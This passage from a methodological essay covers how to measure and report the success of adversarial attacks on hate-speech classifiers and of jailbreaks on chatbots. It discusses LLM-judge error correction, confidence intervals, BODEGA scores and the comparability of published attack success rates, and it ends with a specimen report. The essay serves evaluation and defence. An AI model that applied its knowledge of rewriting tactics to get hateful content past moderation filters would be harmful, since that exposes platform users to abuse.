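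Now add 30 rewrites that are no longer hateful and have also flipped, and suppose the judge wrongly calls 3 of these hateful. Exactly half of the 60 flips are still hateful. The judge calls 22 + 3 of them hateful, or 41.7%, which is already too low. Using the error rates from the unattacked HateBench texts makes the estimate worse:

(0.417 − 0.178) ÷ (0.918 − 0.178) = 32%

With the rates measured on the flips themselves, a TPR of 22/30 and an FPR of 3/30, the formula gives the correct 50%.

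The false positive rate can change in the other direction. When an attack has removed the group's name but left the insult, a judge that reacts to rude language may still label the rewrite hateful. If it does, the valid success rate will be too high. A tester can't use the judge's performance on ordinary posts to predict which effect will be larger.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest recent test of judges on attack results, although its attacks tried to make chatbots comply with harmful requests instead of disguising hate speech. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept only the outputs that one automatic judge had labelled harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these and found 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts).

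Four other judges then labelled 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful according to people. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, although earlier studies had reported good agreement with people. On one model's outputs, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have helped much. In one comparison, the attack that originally seemed strongest came last after the researchers allowed for the judge's false positives. That attack makes many slightly altered attempts and keeps the one most likely to succeed.

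These results are poor partly because of how the outputs were selected. Every harmless output in the set had already fooled one automatic judge, so the set was much harder than a random sample of chatbot outputs. This makes the study weaker evidence about judges in general but more relevant to flips, because an attack also selects flips for fooling an automatic system.

The judges' mistakes overlapped too. On some types of request, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. When all the other judges had mislabelled an output, one judge's accuracy dropped from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. If their mistakes had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A vote among several language models is therefore a poor substitute for human labels, and their agreement on a rewrite is weak evidence that the label is correct.

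A judge's error rates can also differ between two attacks or two classifiers in the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, so the tester needs both error rates for each attack and each classifier.

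Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why it is risky to measure a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) once and reuse them. The correction divides by J = TPR − FPR, which magnifies any mismatch between the reused rates and the judge's actual rates. If a judge flags 5 percentage points more rewrites than the reused rates predict, the corrected share is off by nearly 7 points when J is 0.74 and by 25 points when J is 0.20.

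In Fiedler's test on biology questions, two judges had a J of 0.09 and 0.18 on answers from one language model, but 0.38 and 0.53 on those from another. Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on a corrected comparison. The equivalent for an attack test is to report J for each combination of attack and classifier.

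### When a model judge is good enough

A language model can help with tasks where its mistakes don't directly affect the final rate. It can pick out refusals and fragments for a person to confirm, or check rewrites inside the attack loop. It can also sort a large batch so that people read the doubtful cases first, provided that the tester estimates the rate from a separate random sample.

Sometimes the tester doesn't need a judge. If a new version of a classifier cuts the ASR from 60% to 5%, its valid success rate can't be higher than 5%, whatever the labels are. If the ASR falls only from 60% to 52%, the labels could easily reverse the comparison, so people should read the flips from both versions.

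People should also decide the labels when the rewrites contain coded language or community slang, when the judge has a poor record on the targeted group, or when the judge comes from the same developer as the classifier or the attacker model. Becker and colleagues reviewed only about 10 rewrites by hand for each attack and classifier, which is too few. If 8 out of 10 are still hateful, the true share could be from about half to more than nine-tenths. A few hundred labels for each main result would narrow that range considerably, and the work involved may be modest.

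To validate a judge, the tester first fixes the definition of hate speech and the judge's model version and prompt. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), judges' resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both the model and the wording of the prompt, so the tester must validate again after changing either. The tester then draws a random sample of flips from each attack and classifier, and annotators label them without seeing the judge's answers. The sample must exclude any flips used to improve the prompt.

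The sample gives the judge's TPR and FPR on the texts that matter. The tester can also use it to compare the judge with human annotators, by measuring how often each annotator agrees with the majority of the others and then doing the same for the judge. If the judge agrees with the majority 80% of the time and a typical annotator does so 82% of the time, the judge is roughly as reliable as one more annotator, but not if a typical annotator reaches 95%.

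Once people have labelled a random sample of flips, the tester can use the judge to refine their answer instead of replacing it. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ was more dependable in his simulations than reusing one set of error rates. It starts with the human labels and adjusts for how typical the sample was:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in all flips − judge's share in sample)

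Suppose there are 1,000 flips, and people label 44% of a random sample of 200 as hateful. The judge labels 52% of that sample as hateful but only 50% of all 1,000, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many hateful rewrites. The method multiplies this difference by a weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a λ of 0.7, the estimate is 44% + 0.7 × (50% − 52%), or 42.6%. If the judge's answers are only weakly related to the human labels, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will stay close to 44%.

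## Reporting and comparing success rates

After relabelling, a tester has an attack success rate (ASR) and an estimate of the share of successful attacks that left the text's correct label unchanged. Both come from samples, so different texts would have given somewhat different figures. Before comparing these figures with other testers', the tester needs to know how much they could vary by chance.

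### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an observed rate. If testers repeated the experiment many times with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula adds and subtracts a margin of z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96. This formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%, where many attack results lie. For example, if an attack succeeds on all 120 texts, the margin is zero, even though the true rate could be below 100%.

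The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)  
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 120 flips out of 120, it runs from 97% to 100%.

In HateBench, TextFooler flipped Perspective's classification of about 116 of 120 texts, and about 22 of 30 checked rewrites were still equivalently hateful. The interval for the flip rate has a centre of 0.952 and a half-width of 0.035, so it runs from about 0.92 to 0.99. The interval for the share of rewrites that were still equivalently hateful has a centre of 0.707 and a half-width of 0.151, so it runs from about 0.56 to 0.86.

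The valid success rate is the product of the two, or 0.71. If A is the ASR from n texts, and v is the share of m relabelled flips that kept their label, the variance of the product is approximately:

v²A(1 − A)/n + A²v(1 − v)/m

The first term is the uncertainty from the attack (0.00014 here), and the second is the uncertainty from the human check (0.0061), so the 30 labels account for about 98% of the variance. Multiplying the ASR of 0.966 by the two ends of the label interval gives a rough range for the valid success rate, from 0.54 to 0.83. Reporting the ASR to three decimal places does not make the valid success rate precise when only 30 rewrites have been checked.

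### How many flips to relabel

The same formula gives the number of labels a tester needs. If D is the largest acceptable margin of error for the valid success rate, setting the variance equal to (D/z)² and solving for m gives:

m = A²v(1 − v) ÷ [(D/z)² − v²A(1 − A)/n]

The tester knows A and n once the attack has run. A small pilot can provide a guess for v. Without a pilot, 0.5 is a fairly cautious choice. Suppose 600 of 1,000 eligible texts flip, and the tester estimates from a pilot that 70% of the flips are still hateful.

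| Margin wanted | Flips to relabel |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 31 |
| ±5 points | 142 |
| ±3 points | More than the 600 available |

Labelling all 600 flips would give a margin of 3.1 points, and only a larger set of original texts could reduce it further. The HateBench example has only 120 original texts, so its margin would be wider even with every flip labelled. If annotators had read all 116 flips and found 85 still hateful, the interval for 85 out of 120 would run from 0.62 to 0.78. A margin of five points would require about 320 original texts, with every flip relabelled.

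These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for annotators who make the same mistakes or for test texts that differ from those a platform receives. They also assume that the texts are independent, so 1,000 posts made up of ten near-copies of each of 100 posts contain much less information than 1,000 independent posts.

When two attacks use the same texts, the tester should compare them text by text. Suppose attack A flips the classifier's decision on 60 of 100 posts and attack B flips it on 50. McNemar's test uses only the posts that one attack flipped and the other didn't. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each of those posts were equally likely to be flipped by either attack. If 12 posts flipped only under A and 2 only under B, the p-value is 0.013. If 30 flipped only under A and 20 only under B, it is 0.20.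 Because the success rates are 60% and 50% in both cases, readers can't run the test from the rates alone. The tester should publish the result for each text, or at least the number of texts flipped only by each attack.

### Scores that combine flips, meaning and spelling

Some researchers avoid reporting several numbers by multiplying them. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. Each rewrite receives:

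BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning, and the character score is an edit distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack's final score is the average over all texts, including failed attempts, which score zero.

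Because this design multiplies the scores, it needs no cut-off for how much a text may change. The journal version, *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, points out that researchers who report only the fall in accuracy have to set such a limit, and that there is no clear way to set it across different tasks. With a product, an attacker who turns every text into gibberish scores low, as does one who alters almost nothing but rarely changes the classifier's decision.

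But very different attacks can get similar scores. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked three classifiers on five kinds of misinformation. Against BERT on tweets about COVID-19, the SINAI team scored 0.41 and an older attack, BERT-Attack, 0.42. SINAI changed the classifier's decision on 47% of the texts, with a semantic score of 0.89, while BERT-Attack changed it on 74%, with a semantic score of 0.60. A platform worried about the number of evasions would want to know which kind of attack it faced.

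The multiplication also gives a precise-looking weight to a component that may be wrong. The organisers drew 100 successful rewrites from each team's attack on one fact-checking classifier, an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa that compares a claim with evidence. Two people judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning, and a third resolved conflicts. The last column below multiplies the share of flips by the result of this human check.

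| Team | Flips | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA | Meaning kept (people) | Flips × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

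The human ranking is almost the reverse of the BODEGA ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94. TextTrojaners chose replacement words that suited the surrounding text, whether or not they kept the original meaning. OpenFact's rewrites changed details such as times and places. Changing 1990 to 1991 hardly affects either similarity score, but it can make a true claim false, in which case the classifier's new verdict may be correct.

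Przybyła and colleagues chose fact-checking for the human evaluation because small changes matter so much in that task, so the table shows BODEGA at its worst. The judges' initial agreement was also only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those limits can't explain a gap between 7% and 96%. In a hate speech test, changing the name of a group is the equivalent of changing a year in fact-checking.

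SINAI's 99% shows that text with lookalike characters was still understandable. It doesn't show that readers would miss the tampering, because the judges saw the differences highlighted and had to say whether the meaning survived. The organisers suggest the result shows that lookalike characters can deceive the eye, but they acknowledge elsewhere that readers may distrust odd lettering and that their evaluation doesn't directly measure this.

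Multiplying by character similarity penalises a paraphrase that keeps the insult, because it uses different words. The product also does not account for the number of queries. In propaganda detection against a small neural network, TextTrojaners scored 0.70 with 593 queries per text, while TurQUaz scored 0.68 with only 96.

The 2023 paper recommends reporting the separate measures for a fuller picture, and *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which uses BODEGA, also notes that readers can interpret them separately. Readers who distrust BLEURT can then replace its score with human judgements, as in the last column of the table, which they couldn't do if given only the 0.82.

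### When two rates measure the same thing

Two success rates may not be comparable even when they are reported as separate figures with narrow intervals. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of jailbreaking attacks on chatbots fail before the reporting stage.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. Each ASR estimates an underlying probability of success, and the first requirement, conceptual coherence, is that these probabilities be comparable. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three. A larger trial won't show which treatment is better, because the two figures measure different things. The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each ASR be a good estimate of the probability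 it stands for.

To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests the sample represents, what the attacker knows and may do, and how to combine several attempts at a request into one result. The name "attack success rate" can mislead on this last point, because the figure is usually the share of requests for which an attack eventually worked, not the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

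One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varied a chatbot's settings and 31% for an attack that searched for a misleading suffix. The first rate came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues object that only one attack got 392 tries. They don't object to the number itself, and an attacker may well have that many. They suggest that a fairer comparison would also have scored the suffix attack on 392 of the 500 suffixes it produced during its search.

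Their own experiment shows why the difference matters. They varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words and drew 49 responses to each request at each setting. The chance that a single response complied stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily. More randomness moved many requests from almost no chance of success per response to a small chance, which is enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

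In a classifier test, the randomness has to come from the attacker model. A model that produces more varied rewrites could have a higher success rate over 50 tries even if its average rewrite is no better at evasion. Attacks should therefore be compared using the same query budget, and a report should include the success rate after the first try as well as after the last.

The warning about the choice of requests also applies to tests of content classifiers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The equivalent in a hate speech test is a harmless post with the gold label "hateful". If the classifier wrongly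 flags the post and then passes a rewrite of it, the test counts the corrected mistake as a successful attack.

A jailbreak test needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, so the judge's errors affect its ASR. In a classifier test, the tester can compare the classifier's verdicts before and after the attack, so a plain ASR that counts flipped verdicts is always available and contains no judge error. Judge error enters when the tester asks the more interesting question of whether the altered text still deserves its original label.

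A single rewrite that is still hateful and gets past the filter proves that the weakness exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that every attack has to produce a measurement.

### Whose definition of harm

Conceptual coherence depends on knowing what each tester counted as success, and papers often omit this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers about attacks on language models, 66 of which reported an ASR. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none. Some papers fell into more than one group.

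The researchers then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They ran two attacks on two older chatbots, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and gave the same 2,080 responses to eight evaluators from the papers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, following a written rule.

The weaker attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3 according to the human labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer, but with OpenAI's moderation model they were 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-2 look safer. Only the difference measured with OpenAI's model remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

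The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's model flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human annotator did not count, and 32 of them were refusals according to the phrase list, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The disagreement therefore came partly from different views of what counts as harm and partly from error. The ASR also depended on the cut-off. With one GPT-4o prompt that rated harm from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5 did.

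Because successes were rare, the evaluators' overall agreement would have hidden how often they disagreed about them. The evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, or 89%, but they split on 39 of the 48 that the human annotator judged successful. A tester should therefore check agreement on the successes as well as overall.

The human labels come from one person, so, as Wan and colleagues say, they are a reference point rather than the truth. The conflicting rankings also come from a comparison in which the two chatbots barely differed. The other attack was stronger by 58 to 91 percentage points under all eight evaluators. So a different definition of harm can reverse a small difference but is unlikely to reverse a very large one.

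The same happens in hate speech tests when one team counts a rewrite as valid if it is still toxic and another counts it only if it still attacks the same group. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, checking the evaluator against a labelled sample, and publishing the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. They also recommend considering a second evaluator to see whether the conclusion holds.

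### What stable rankings prove

Many users of the ASR don't need its exact value, which is the best reply to these criticisms. A researcher who compares attacks with the same texts, classifiers, thresholds and code may only need to rank them, and errors that affect every attack equally won't change the ranking. When Becker and colleagues reran the HateBench attacks on the original 120 texts, the rank correlation between the new and published success rates was 0.96.

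Part of that agreement was almost guaranteed because TweetHate is an open model, and the rerun sent the same texts through the same software to the same classifier. The success rates of PWWS and TextFooler against it matched the originals to three decimal places. The correlation of 0.92 on a fresh sample is better evidence that the order would hold for other hate speech from the same dataset.

Both correlations show that the ASR is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, but they can't show that it is valid. Although the paraphrase attack reliably flips many verdicts, it had the smallest share of flipped texts that were still equivalently hateful in the original study. Counting the other flipped texts as successes inflates the ASR by different amounts for the paraphrase attack and TextFooler. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence about which attack changes more verdicts,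 and weaker evidence about which one gets more hate speech through.

### Did OpenAI's newer model improve?

A stable ranking is not enough to show that a classifier has become more robust. Becker and colleagues compared OpenAI's current moderation model with published results for the older one, using the original 120 texts and a threshold of 0.37 for both models.

| Attack | ASR, older model | ASR, newer model | Change in points |
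|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | −1.7 |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | −6.1 |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | −4.3 |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | +1.7 |
| TextFooler, group words protected | 95.5% | 82.5% | −13.0 |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | −1.9 |

They describe the newer model as slightly more robust, with an improvement of 0.05, or five points. That figure averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so the rise in TextFooler's success rate counts as an improvement. When the rise is subtracted instead, the average fall is 4.2 points, and half of the total comes from the restricted version of TextFooler.

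The reruns against Perspective and TweetHate help show how much of this could be noise. They differed from the published rates by only about one point on average, so the larger changes for OpenAI suggest that something about its model changed. But the paraphrase attack's success rate against TweetHate rose by five points even though TweetHate was the same model as before, so the attack's 1.9-point fall against OpenAI's model is not by itself evidence that the model changed.

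Most of the other changes don't stand out either. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, with about 114 texts per model, TextBugger's fall of 6.1 points has a margin of error of about 10 points. A paired comparison might be more precise, but it needs the results for each text. Only the restricted attack's fall of 13 points is clearly larger than its margin, which is about 8 points. But the older figure in that comparison is one of those that don't fit the main set of texts, so the two models may not have been tested on the same posts.

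Using the same threshold also makes the models hard to compare, because a score of 0.37 may not mean the same thing for both. If the newer model gives higher scores to everything, it will resist more attacks at 0.37 but also flag more harmless posts. Becker and colleagues compared the two on unattacked texts, using the best threshold for each model, and both had an F1 of 0.838. They don't report how many harmless texts each model flags at 0.37, which would show whether the newer one resists more attacks only because it scores everything higher.

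The labels don't resolve the comparison either. TextFooler's higher success rate against the newer model may be harmless, since Becker and colleagues found that it often changed the words for identity groups, and the newer model was plausibly right to pass those rewrites. For paraphrases, correcting for the labels makes the newer model look worse. The share judged equivalently hateful was 44.4% against the older model and 70% against the newer one, so the estimated valid success rate rises from 42% to 64%. But the 70% is 7 rewrites out of 10, with an interval from 40% to 89%, and different people labelled the rewrites in the two studies.

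The same problem weakens a more alarming claim by Becker and colleagues, that a majority of hateful content can evade the newer model even under DeepWordBug, their least effective attack. Multiplying the 71.1% ASR by the 80% of labels kept gives 57%, but the 80% comes from 8 labels out of 10, so the range is roughly 35% to 67%.

The data suggest only that the newer model probably resists some word-level attacks better. To claim a general improvement, a tester would need to run both versions on the posts that both catch, with each threshold set so that they flag the same share of harmless posts. The tester would also use the same attacks and query budgets for both, and have one group of annotators label a few hundred flips from each version without knowing which version they came from. Since a company can withdraw an old model, as OpenAI did here, the tester should save every rewrite, score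 and verdict while both versions are available.

### What the rate leaves out

Even with a perfect comparison of success rates, a platform would still need to know how often people try to evade its classifier and how many ordinary hateful posts the classifier misses. Suppose a site receives 10,000 hateful posts a day and its classifier catches 8,000. The people behind 400 of the caught posts rewrite them and try again, and the valid success rate is 42%, so 168 get through. Halving that rate would stop 84 posts a day, while raising the share of ordinary hateful posts that the classifier catches from 80% to 85% would stop 500.

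The numbers are invented, and a success rate can't supply real ones because the tester decides how many attacks to run. Only the platform's records could suggest how many of its users rewrite blocked posts. The count of 168 posts also doesn't measure harm, which depends on what the posts say and how many people read them, so one threat seen by a million readers may matter more than all the others.

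The success rate also doesn't show how varied the failures are. Sixty flips might come from sixty different weaknesses or from one euphemism the classifier misses, and the second problem is much easier to fix. Only 11 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of the attacks' diversity. A simple alternative is to report counts of valid flips by type of change and by targeted group.

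Finally, a success rate measured on hateful posts doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless ones. If the site in the example wrongly flags 1% of its 990,000 harmless posts, it makes 9,900 mistakes a day, far more than the attackers cause. Attacking harmless posts wouldn't reveal this number either, because it measures how often someone can provoke a false alarm. To measure how often false alarms happen in ordinary use, the tester needs a random sample of unaltered posts.

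### A specimen report

The figures in this example are made up. The margin for each valid success rate comes from the variance formula given earlier, and the other intervals are Wilson intervals.

> **Summary.** After rewriting, 42% of the hateful posts that the classifier had caught got past it and were still hateful (95% interval: 38% to 46%). The plain attack success rate was 60%.

| Item | Result |
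|---|---|
| Question | How often can rewriting get a hateful post past the filter? |
| Target classifier | Classifier A, version 3.2; threshold 0.50, as used on the site |
| Definition of hate speech | The site's published policy, version of June 2026 |
| Original texts | 1,250 English posts by users, drawn at random from posts that moderators had labelled hateful |
| Caught before the attack | 1,004 of 1,250 (80.3%) |
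| No-attack baseline | 4 posts lost their verdict on resubmission; excluded |
| Eligible texts | 1,000 |
| Attacker model | Model B, version and instructions on file; sees the score after each try |
| Query budget | 10 rewrites per post, stopping at the first flip; 5,900 classifier calls in all |
| ASR after 1, 5 and 10 tries | 24%, 50%, 60% |
| Final ASR | 600 of 1,000: 60% (57% to 63%) |
| Human check | Random 200 of the 600 flips, mixed with 100 non-flips and 100 unaltered posts; five annotators per text, who saw neither the originals nor the verdicts |
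| Labelling rule | Majority vote under the site's policy; "can't tell" counts as a lost label |
| Flips still hateful | 140 of 200: 70% (63% to 76%); 52 not hateful, 8 "can't tell" |
| Non-flips still hateful | 93 of 100 |
| Unaltered hateful posts given their original label | 47 of 50 |
| **Valid success rate** | **60% × 70% = 42% (38% to 46%)** |
| Same group and same claim, judged separately beside the original | 112 of 200: 56%, or 34% of eligible posts (29% to 38%) |
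| Types of valid flip | 88 indirect wording, 31 altered spelling, 21 other |
| Harmless posts flagged at the same threshold | 36 of 1,200 unaltered posts: 3.0% (2.2% to 4.1%) |
| Not measured | How often users rewrite blocked posts; how many people see them; other languages; attacks with more than 10 tries |
| Saved for later comparisons | Every rewrite, score, verdict and individual annotation, under restricted access |
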